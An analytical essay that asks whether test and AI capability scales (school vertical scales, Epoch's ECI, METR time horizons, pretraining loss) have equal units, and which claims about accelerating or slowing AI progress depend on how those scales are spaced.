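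Student growth percentiles also use ranks. They show what percentage of pupils with similar earlier scores a pupil now outscores. The Georgia Department of Education calls it a common misconception that measuring progress requires a vertical scale, and draws a comparison with how pediatricians track children's height and weight. But growth percentiles cannot show whether growth slows with age, because the typical pupil is near the 50th percentile every year.

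A rank-based gap can stay the same even when two groups grow by different amounts. In an example from Bond and Lang, a test has five possible scores, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Three white children score a, c and e, and a year later b, d and e. Three Black children score a, a and b, and a year later b, b and c. When every white child is compared with every Black child, the white child is ahead in six pairs, behind in one and level in two, in both years. But only two white children moved up, one from a to b and one from c to d, while all three Black children moved up, two from a to b and one from b to c. The groups gained equally only if the move from c to d is as large as the moves from a to b and from b to c combined.

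*Test Score Measurement and the Black-White Test Score Gap* (Penney, 2017) proposes a way of standardizing scores that gives the same result after any order-preserving rescaling. Penney argues that the new scores have interval properties under fairly weak assumptions, and recommends them as a check on other results. The assumptions are essential, because percentile ranks also stay the same after any such rescaling but do not have equal units of achievement.

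The choice of units can affect policy advice too. Economists model how a child's present skills and the parents' investments produce later skills. Freyberger (2021), in *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models*, shows that with one popular type of model, changing a skill measure from years to months can alter both the estimated effect of parental investment and its recommended timing. Many results stated in terms of positions in the skill distribution avoid this problem.

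### Are scales close enough to equal units?

The best argument for using ordinary scores is that the units of any smooth scale are nearly equal over a short range. If two pupils start at 400 and 402 and gain 20 and 30 points, only a scale whose units change size very sharply could make the first gain larger. Many comparisons within a grade are like this. A growth curve from grade 2 to grade 9 covers a much longer range, so gradual changes in unit size can add up.

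In a simulation, Choi compared the scale from ignorance to mastery with an ordinary IRT scale, and each failed to detect only 0.2 percent of real growth. This gives some support for using either scale to find out who has improved, but it does not test whether the scales show the same acceleration in growth.

The most systematic evidence comes from surveys. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked people in the United States and Britain to place the 11 possible answers to a life satisfaction question on a line, to show how far apart they had taken the answers to be. Their measure of unevenness is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole line. The average was 0.17, which they describe as only mildly uneven.

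They then tested published findings on wellbeing. A rescaling of plausible unevenness could reverse the direction of about 25 percent of them. When they allowed any order-preserving rescaling, this rose to about 60 percent. The relative sizes of effects were much more sensitive to rescaling, even when the directions held. For instance, the estimated income needed to make up for losing a job could vary substantially.

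This is reassuring if we only want to know whether an effect is positive or negative. But whether growth slows depends on the relative sizes of the yearly gains. The rescaling that straightened the growth of Briggs's average pupil has an unevenness of only 0.10 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, if we divide the range from 0 to 1.8 logits into ten equal steps. That is less uneven than the average survey respondent's scale, but it is enough to turn yearly gains that fall by half into steady growth.

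We also don't know how uneven test scales are. Survey respondents can say how they spaced the answers, but pupils can't tell us how far apart scores of 14 and 15 are.

### Between ordinal and interval

Researchers may know that some differences on a scale are larger than others without knowing that its units are equal. Nielsen gives the example of three students with SAT scores of 1000, 1500 and 1510. It is plausible that the second student is closer to the third than to the first, even if the larger gap is not exactly 50 times the smaller one.

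Larroulet Philippi argues that many scales belong in this middle ground. To treat a scale as merely ordinal, a researcher must either be certain that its steps are wildly unequal or be unable to rule out any degree of inequality, and few researchers are in either position. Even the Mohs scale, the standard example of an ordinal scale, may not be merely ordinal. Friedrich Mohs thought its steps were roughly similar in size except the last, from 9 to 10, and later measurements largely confirmed this.

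Partial knowledge of this kind can secure some claims about growth. Larroulet Philippi imagines a researcher who knows that no step is three or more times as large as any other. Suppose we knew this about the points on NWEA's reading scale. A pupil who stays at the average gains 14.7 points between grades 2 and 3 and 4.8 between grades 5 and 6. Even if each later point were nearly three times as large as each earlier one, the earlier gain would still be larger. But the gain between grades 4 and 5 is 6.9 points, which could represent more growth than the 14.7. We could then say that growth was slower by grade 6 than in grade 3, but not that it slowed every year.

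Knowing the direction of the unevenness would also help show whether growth speeds up or slows down. Larroulet Philippi describes a scale whose only permissible rescalings are those that never make points longer toward the top. For these rescalings, g″ is zero or negative, so if growth slows on the original scale, neither term of the formula for acceleration is positive, and growth slows on every permissible scale. The respondents in Ballou's poll who thought that mastering the harder items took more mathematics believed instead that points should get longer toward the top. If they are right, a slowdown on the published scale may not be real, but a speed-up would be.

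No one has yet established such a limit or direction for a vertical scale, and the violation rates from cancellation checks do not provide one.

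## Do AI capability scales have equal units?

Researchers who track AI systems over several years face the same problem as schools that track children. They compare systems on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark is useful only for a while, because early systems score close to zero on it and the best systems a few years later get almost everything right. To compare systems from different years, researchers have to put easy and hard benchmarks on one vertical scale.

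The research group Epoch AI publishes such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. School scales usually link tests through shared items, whereas the ECI links benchmarks through systems that have taken more than one of them. One advantage is that a released AI system, unlike a child, can stay the same from one test to the next. But the links are sparse. The 2025 paper behind the index used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs.

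In that paper, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the model as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's discrimination and σ is the logistic curve. This is the two-parameter IRT model, with a benchmark's average score in place of the chance of a correct answer.

As with school tests, the analyst has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Fixing these two scores does not determine where a system between them belongs.

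In its FAQ, Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear and says that in theory a 10-point jump "should be equally 'impressive'" whether it is from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. Epoch AI's claim of equal units resembles NWEA's statement that a point on its school scale is the same amount of learning everywhere on the scale.

If the model holds, both jumps multiply the odds on any one benchmark by the same factor, where the odds are the score divided by its shortfall from 100 percent. The factor differs between benchmarks. By the 2025 estimates, 10 points are about 0.4 of the original units, which would multiply the odds by 1.5 on a benchmark with a discrimination of 1 and by 2.2 on one with a discrimination of 2.

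### The assumed curve sets the spacing

Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve for simplicity. They assume that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability and flatten out when a benchmark is much too hard or too easy. They also note that benchmark scores tend to follow such a curve over time and as developers use more computing power. This supports an S shape but not the logistic curve in particular, and other S-shaped curves can give very different spacing.

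Here is an invented example with five systems and three benchmarks of rising difficulty.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 12% | – | – |
| System 2 | 50% | 12% | – |
| System 3 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| System 4 | – | 88% | 50% |
| System 5 | – | – | 88% |

With the logistic curve and discriminations of 1, progress is steady, with each system two units above the one before. If the analyst instead uses the curve 1 − exp(−exp(x)) for every benchmark, where x is α(C − D), the gains shrink. This curve approaches 100 percent faster than it rises from zero, so on benchmark A the gain from 50 to 88 percent is only 0.66 times as large as the gain from 12 to 50. Systems 2 and 3 also took benchmark B, where they scored 12 and 50 percent. To fit those scores to the smaller gap between the two systems, the analyst has to give B a higher discrimination, which makes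 the next gain smaller still. With the mirror image of this curve, exp(−exp(−x)), the gains grow instead. The table sets the first gain to 1 on each scale.

| Curve | System 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − exp(−exp(x)) | 1 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| exp(−exp(−x)) | 1 | 1.51 | 2.29 | 3.47 |

All three models fit the nine scores perfectly, but progress is steady in the first, slows down in the second and speeds up in the third.

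Real data can help an analyst choose between curves, because there are more scores than parameters to estimate. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores and about 250 parameters. An analyst could therefore test which curve shape fits best, assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness.

It is doubtful that a benchmark's score follows a single logistic curve, because the score is an average over many questions and the curve's shape depends on how the benchmark's makers spread the difficulty. Suppose half the questions have a Rasch difficulty of −3 and half have a difficulty of 3. A system whose ability rises in equal steps from −3 to −1, 1 and 3 scores 25, 45, 55 and 75 percent. An analyst who fits a single logistic curve with a discrimination of 1 to those scores gets unequal gains of 0.89, 0.41 and 0.89. If the analyst lets each benchmark have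 its own increasing curve, as in nonparametric IRT, the scores determine only the order of the systems.

The ECI is probably less sensitive to the choice of curve than the invented example. Its values correlate at about 0.97 with the systems' ranks, so a chart of ranks over time looks much like a chart of ECI scores. The systems are therefore spread fairly evenly along the scale, and the overall shape of the chart does not depend much on the exact spacing between them.

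The correlation with ranks does not show that the units are equal. The numbers from 1 to 10 also correlate at 0.97 with their squares, although the gaps between the squares grow from 3 to 19. Ranks are also not a sensible standard of equal spacing, because they depend on how many systems companies release. The same improvement would raise the top rank by 1 if released all at once and by 100 if released in a hundred small versions.

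### A scale that stretches the top on purpose

In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) present uneven stretching as an advantage. GIM is a benchmark from Meta with 820 problems that require several kinds of reasoning at once. They estimate ability by applying a two-parameter model to the log odds of the scores. Compared with average scores, the resulting scale stretches differences among the best systems and compresses differences in the middle. They call this "precisely the property we want" in a benchmark designed to stay useful as systems improve.

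This is a good reason to use the scale for a leaderboard, where readers mostly want to tell the best systems apart, but it isn't evidence that a logit at the top represents as much capability as a logit in the middle. Abilities and average scores correlate at about 0.99 on GIM, so here too the spacing between systems can differ despite a very high correlation.

The spacing matters for one of the paper's main findings, that extra thinking brings diminishing returns. Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.62 logits when its thinking level went from low to medium, and 0.31 when it went from medium to high. In odds, the gains are 0.99 and 0.76, so the second is smaller by about a quarter instead of a half. A scale that stretched the top further could make the second gain larger than the first. The steps from low to medium and from medium to high also need not add equal amounts of thinking.

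### Odds of winning

Some scales have units with a clearer meaning. Elo ratings, which come from chess, describe the odds of winning. A player rated d points above an opponent has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 of winning. A lead of 100 points means odds of 1.78 to 1, and 400 points means 10 to 1, whether the players are beginners or champions. This is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of an item, and one logit is about 174 points. Some websites rate chatbots similarly, by asking users which of two answers they prefer.

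Anyone can check whether the odds combine as the model requires. If A beats B in two games out of three, and B beats C in two out of three, then A should beat C in four out of five. If results fit the model across the whole scale, a 100-point difference means the same change in the odds anywhere on it.

In games, being better mostly means being more likely to win, so the odds of winning are close to, but not exactly, what people want to measure. The best chess programs practically never lose to a human, but that is largely because they don't make serious mistakes, and few people would call them a million times better at chess. The odds are a worse measure of skill in programming or mathematics. A system that outscores another on 999 out of 1,000 coding tests might do so by avoiding small slips, without being anywhere near 1,000 times as good a programmer.

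### Human working time

METR measures an AI system's time horizon in minutes and hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain the calculation. Software engineers attempt 228 tasks, usually with about four attempts per task, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For the 29 percent of tasks with too few valid times, it uses a time supplied by an expert. It then estimates the length of task that each AI system completes half the time, which is about 4 minutes for GPT-4.

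This is a ratio scale of task length, because it has a true zero and a two-hour task takes people twice as long as a one-hour task. That does not make it a ratio scale of capability, just as a pupil who can read twice as long a book as another is not necessarily twice as good a reader.

METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If minutes were equal units of capability, the 426-minute gain between them would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. If doublings were the equal units, the gain would be 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.2 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The measurements are equally consistent with both descriptions, though the second sounds more reasonable to most people.

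There is some reason to treat doublings of the time horizon as equal units. The time people need may grow exponentially with difficulty, since a mathematician can do a multiplication in seconds but may need weeks for a hard proof. Differences in how long people take also tend to be proportional, so a slower worker might take twice as long on both short and long tasks. If time does grow exponentially with difficulty, a steady rise in the difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can handle would produce exponential growth in horizons. But this is a hypothesis about human work, and data on horizons alone cannot confirm it.

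### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. Under this assumption, each doubling of that time lowers a given system's log odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by reanalyzing the results of 26 systems with a curve that can rise faster in some places than in others.

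The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new model predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used.

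Their difficulty scale is a kind of Rasch scale, so we have no more reason to think its units are equal than we do for other logit scales. But the flat stretch between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks is stronger evidence than an ordinary comparison of distances, because tasks that are equally hard on one scale are equally hard on every scale that preserves order. A rescaling could make the small difference between these tasks look large only by stretching that part of the scale very sharply.

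Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons, on a logarithmic scale, almost exactly match the Rasch abilities from their own model after the abilities are shifted and stretched (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's horizons match these abilities more closely than they match Nguyen and Fithian's improved estimates of the horizons. Equal distances on METR's logarithmic chart may therefore be closer to equal changes in the log odds of success than to true doublings of task length. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is could bend again on tasks longer than METR's, which take at most about 30 hours.

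They call METR's approach "capability anchoring" and cite the Lexile reading scale as an earlier example. This approach has the same limits as the anchors for school tests.

### Difficulty levels written in advance

A scale can also take its units from a description of the tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. Each rubric describes levels from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions using these rubrics. A system's ability on a demand is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

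These abilities have an advantage over the ECI because they do not depend on which other AI systems are in the data. Epoch AI refits the ECI model when it adds systems or benchmarks, which can slightly shift the scores of old systems.

Zhou and colleagues say they designed their scales as ratio scales, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(level − 1) can answer a question of a given level, or one in 10 at level 2 and one in 100 at level 3. The share of people who succeed therefore falls about tenfold with each level, so the level is essentially the logarithm of how rare success is.

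This gives the steps a meaning, but only in terms of people. If more schools taught calculus, a calculus question would drop to a lower level without becoming any easier for a machine. Doubling the level also doesn't double any obvious quantity, since going from level 2 to level 4 takes the share from one in 10 to one in 1,000. The paper acknowledges that the rubrics show only an order and that the ratings are whole numbers. It checked how well GPT-4o's ratings agree with human ratings, which is a separate question from whether they follow the tenfold rule.

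*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) measures difficulty in bits instead of human success rates. The test asks for the next terms of a sequence, such as one that begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia and follows the pattern "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy." Difficulty combines the information needed to specify the pattern to a chosen language model with the logarithm of the number of steps the model needs to work out the answer from that pattern. One more bit doubles an upper limit on the work of searching for the solution.

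Hernández-Orallo calls this a ratio scale and recommends it for measuring the pace of AI progress. Its steps are equal in the sense that each additional bit doubles the search effort, but the test doesn't show whether capability is proportional to bits or to search effort, which rises exponentially as bits rise steadily. The difficulties also depend on the language model used to calculate them. Among twelve systems, ability in bits had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the ECI, but a rank correlation cannot show whether the two scales are spaced alike.

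### A straight line and an exponential

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. If new systems gained 5 points every six months, their ECI scores would rise in a straight line, while their time horizons would grow exponentially, by about fourfold every year.

Ho and colleagues estimated the relation on their original scale as

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

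with an R² of 0.85. The table applies this formula to four systems, with o1-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 at their "high" settings. The horizons are the formula's predictions, not METR's measurements.

| System | Capability, C | Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in C | Predicted time horizon | Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 0% | 4 minutes | 0% |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 53% | 30 minutes | 15% |
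| o4-mini | 2.47 | 83% | 93 minutes | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 100% | 181 minutes | 100% |

On the capability scale, o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Measured in minutes, it is less than a sixth of the way, and o4-mini is at the halfway point. The models are in the same order on both scales.

The ECI is closely related to the logarithm of the time horizon, but this does not show that either has equal units. Both methods use a logistic curve to turn success rates into distances, so they could share the same distortion. Even if their results were entirely independent, a good fit would show only that equal steps on the ECI match equal ratios between time horizons, not that those steps or ratios are equal amounts of capability.

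A purpose outside the tests can sometimes settle the choice of unit. An employer who pays by the hour has a reason to measure tasks in minutes, because longer tasks cost more in wages. Even then, the unit would be the cost of the work, and a system that completes only half of the eight-hour tasks it attempts does not save a full day's wages on each one.

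## Which claims about faster or slower AI progress depend on the scale?

Since late 2025, researchers have reported several times that AI has begun to improve faster. Nearly all of these reports compare the rate of progress on one part of a scale with the rate on a higher part, so their conclusions depend on how the scale is spaced. The table lists the main claims, along with a common claim that progress is slowing and a kind of claim that depends only on the order of scores.

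| Quantity | Unit | Reported change | Could an order-preserving rescaling undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score so far | ECI point | from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024 | Yes, but a smooth one only if the change was gradual |
| METR time horizon | doubling of task length | 40 percent faster from October 2024 | Yes, on the same condition |
| Anthropic's own capability index | index point | 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Yes, on the same condition |
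| Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | log-perplexity | 7.1 times as fast since February 2026 | Only a very uneven one |
| Score on a nearly saturated benchmark | percent correct | smaller and smaller gains | Yes |
| Time between two fixed scores | month | differs between companies | No |

### The faster trend from 2024

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI identified the 17 systems that had set a new ECI record over four years. It fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, and the best fit placed the join at April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. Resampling the data gave 90 percent intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for this ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40 percent speed-up in October 2024.

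The ECI record stood at about 127 in April 2024. If we count each point above 127 as about half a point, the two lines become one. This rescaling has a kink at 127, and a smooth rescaling could not remove a sudden break. But 17 records in four years are too few to show that this break was sudden. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve. Elsewhere, it notes that its method for detecting accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, while real accelerations might be more continuous.

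Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and tested how well each predicted later systems. For the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of math benchmarks, the best description overall was two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all earlier kinds of model. The line for reasoning models began with a jump and was two to three times as steep as the other.

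For any one of these measures, though, several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. If one of those curves is right, a smooth rescaling can straighten it. For example, exponential growth becomes a straight line when we take the logarithm of each score's distance from a suitable starting point.

In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models were improving by 14 points a year and other models by 6. The two groups overlap in time but barely in score. The record-setting models without reasoning run from 126 (GPT-4) to 138 (GPT-4.5), and the reasoning models from 137 (o1-mini) to 162 (Claude Fable 5). The rates therefore describe different parts of the scale, and a scale that compressed the range above 137 would bring them closer together. A safer comparison is that o1-mini reached 137 more than five months before GPT-4.5 did, although the margins of error leave even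 that order in some doubt.

### Did the tests change at the same time?

A change in the tests used to measure progress can make steady progress appear to have a sudden break. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in math, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers were training models for such tasks. In the ECI model, these newer benchmarks have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, or about twice without a penalty that holds the estimates down.

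The model adjusts for higher discrimination, so this alone does not inflate progress. On a benchmark that is twice as steep, the same rise in log odds counts as half as much capability. But progress can be inflated if the new benchmarks measure a somewhat different skill. Suppose a school's math tests shift toward fractions in the year when a class begins to study them. Scores on the new items rise quickly, and in a model with only one ability, this appears partly as higher discrimination and partly as faster growth in mathematics. The ECI may have shifted toward reasoning in the same way. The evidence is only suggestive, since a real surge in reasoning could also make the newer benchmarks look steeper.

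METR's task suite also combines two sets of tasks. Roughly the easiest quarter are short, single software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks that take many steps. Systems' scores rose faster after they passed about 25 percent, which is close to the boundary between the two sets.

Long tasks probably discriminate more sharply than short ones, because one mistake can spoil the whole task. If a system's chance of getting a single step right rises from 90 to 95 percent, it gains 0.75 logits on that step. Its chance of getting all 20 steps of a longer task right rises from 12 to 36 percent, a gain of 1.40 logits. Steady improvement on single steps would look faster once long tasks began to determine the score.

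An odd result from METR fits this account. If we change all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, its estimated time horizon falls by about 25 percent, even though its results are now better. METR fits one curve to each system's results on all the tasks, so the curve's slope is a compromise between short tasks, where the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, and long tasks, where it falls quickly. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve is steeper and drops to 50 percent success at a shorter task length.

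The math index also combines older and newer benchmarks. Only one of its four main benchmarks dates from before 2024, and that benchmark's discrimination is 30 to 40 percent lower than that of the others. The three measures that show acceleration may therefore share a distortion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Progress did not speed up on Epoch AI's fourth measure, a single benchmark called WeirdML V2 that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The benchmark has fairly low discrimination and does not join old tests to new ones, so the artifact explanation predicts steady progress on it. Epoch AI suggests instead that developers have not focused their recent training on work under such tight limits. It adds that WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect.

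The report also warns that the other three measures are concentrated in programming and math, where a computer can check the answers, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. This is close to the artifact explanation. In both explanations, the measures rose faster because they test the skills that improved most. People still disagree about whether to call that faster progress in AI capability as a whole.

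### Two companies over the same stretch

Comparing companies can help test whether the scale alone produced the break. If each ECI point simply represented a smaller improvement above some score, every company should have seemed to speed up on passing that score. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed none that year, but their trend steepened in late 2025.

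We can use Epoch AI's September figures to calculate how long each company took to get from its first model at one score to its first model at another.

| Stretch of the ECI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 130 to 145 | 7.1 months | 15.3 months |
| 145 to 160 | 12.2 months | 8.3 months |

Respacing the index cannot change these times. OpenAI covered the first stretch about twice as fast as Anthropic, and Anthropic covered the second about one and a half times as fast as OpenAI, so no scale makes both companies' progress steady. Errors of two or three points in the scores could move some of the dates by several months. If enough dates moved in the wrong direction, the reversal in which company was faster would nearly disappear.

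This is evidence against uneven units explaining everything, but what the tests measure may still have changed. New reasoning benchmarks would favor whichever company first trained its models for reasoning, and could even change the order of systems on the index.

### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

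The later gains are all higher on the index than the earlier ones. If a point at the top represents about half as much capability as a point lower down, there was no acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

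The index's spacing is also least certain at the top. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the internal index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score more uncertain. Near the ceiling of a benchmark, one more percentage point can count for as much as many points in the middle. The size of the latest gains therefore depends heavily on the tail of the logistic curve, on a few hard benchmarks, or on both. Ho and colleagues found a related weakness in the original ECI. It probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few systems had done well on them.

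A sudden break in progress would still appear after smooth rescaling, but the data do not clearly show one. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as steep as before, also fit it well. A jump could come from a single larger model, whereas a steeper slope suggests that research has sped up.

Nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's speed-up is just the 2024 gain from training on reasoning, which reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. If so, each company's rate of progress has doubled once, but the rate at the frontier of AI has not doubled twice.

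Outsiders cannot redo the analysis on another scale. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also drew on about fifteen interviews and on data about computing power, staff and AI use. Some of this evidence doesn't depend on an index, but no one can derive the number 1.9 from it.

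People already dispute exact factors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the report. If that indicator is an index of this kind, making the later points 10 percent longer or shorter would change 1.97 to 2.17 or 1.77. A spacing that nobody has justified to within 10 percent therefore cannot show whether the true figure is above or below 2.

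### A measure with a natural unit

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so on text it has not seen:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 0.50 has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 2 here, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

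In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two joined lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

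Units of loss have a meaning of their own. If the figures are natural logarithms, a fall of 0.156 means that the model gives each piece of the actual text about 17 percent more probability on average. Switching from loss to perplexity, which keeps models in the same order, would lower the ratio only from 7.1 to about 6.4, because loss has fallen by only about 0.2 in total since 2022. The speed-up would disappear only on a scale where a unit of loss suddenly shrinks to a seventh of its length within that narrow range. The sample of code also stayed the same, so new tests cannot have caused the break.

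It is less clear how long the faster rate will last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that the break coincides with an OpenAI model from about March 2026, which company president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. If so, part of the fall in loss since February is delayed progress. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, the loss has fallen by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate.

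The larger difficulty is that pretraining loss does not even reliably rank finished systems by capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers and that pretraining loss does not measure. Rescaling the loss cannot account for this difference, because two models with the same loss would still get the same score.

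This is also why we can't use the loss record to confirm or refute the ECI break of 2024. OpenAI's loss kept falling slowly that year, as we would expect whether the gains came from reinforcement learning or the ECI break was an artifact.

In a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to use perplexity as a common measure for safety standards. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit doesn't need equal units, since a company only has to know whether a model has crossed it. It does need the scale to rank models correctly, so that a model with a lower loss is more capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing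 Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One problem Anthropic raises is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

### Slowing near the top of a benchmark

Claims that AI is slowing down often rest on benchmarks that the best systems have nearly mastered. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years. After that, gains in percent correct must shrink, because scores cannot exceed 100%.

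Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 88 to 95 to 98 percent in successive years. The yearly gain falls from 7 points to 3, but in logits both gains are 0.95. Now suppose that 1 percent of the questions have a wrong answer in the key, so that a perfect system scores 99. If we calculate the logits with 99 as the maximum instead of 100, the gains rise from 1.09 to 1.42. The same three scores can therefore show slowing, steady or accelerating progress, depending on the scale and on whether we adjust for the faulty questions.

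Scores that stop rising would stay flat on any scale. But if they have reached the benchmark's maximum, we can't tell from them whether the systems are still improving, because the benchmark can no longer rank those systems.

The time-horizon scale has no upper limit, but METR's tasks limit how long a horizon it can measure. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an online explainer written when the longest horizon was 12 hours, says that this was close to the most METR could measure. The estimates become noisy well before that limit. In the data that Epoch AI used, the interval for GPT-4 runs from 2.5 to 9.7 minutes, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes. An apparent flattening or surge among the newest systems could easily be noise. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026)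 says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The time a benchmark takes to saturate is not a good measure of the speed of AI progress either. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark with a steep curve is likely to saturate quickly, because a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. If newer benchmarks are steeper, they will saturate sooner even when progress is steady.

### Claims that need only order

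Some claims about the pace of AI hold however the scale is spaced, including claims about how many months one group of developers trails another. In Epoch AI's September figures, o1 scored 143 in December 2024, and the first Chinese model to match it came 7.2 months later. The lag was 8.0 months for GPT-5's score of 150 and 7.1 months for GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 155. Chinese developers therefore took almost exactly as long as the leaders to get from 143 to 155. An error of two points in a score would move a date by about seven weeks, so the small differences between the lags mean little.

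How long a system stays in the lead also depends only on order. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that GPT-4 had the longest run at the top of the ECI. In the September figures, it led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it in February 2024. From o1-mini's release in September 2024 to the end of August 2026, no system led for more than 104 days. The lead now changes more often, which could be because progress is faster, more companies are competing, or companies are releasing smaller improvements more frequently.

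Fixed thresholds are more informative when they matter for their own sake. A company may want to know when a system will first complete half of a set of day-long tasks, and a regulator may want to know when one will first pass a particular safety test. The dates of these events don't depend on the spacing of any scale. A forecast of the date may still depend on the spacing, because a straight line through past scores on one scale becomes a curve on another.
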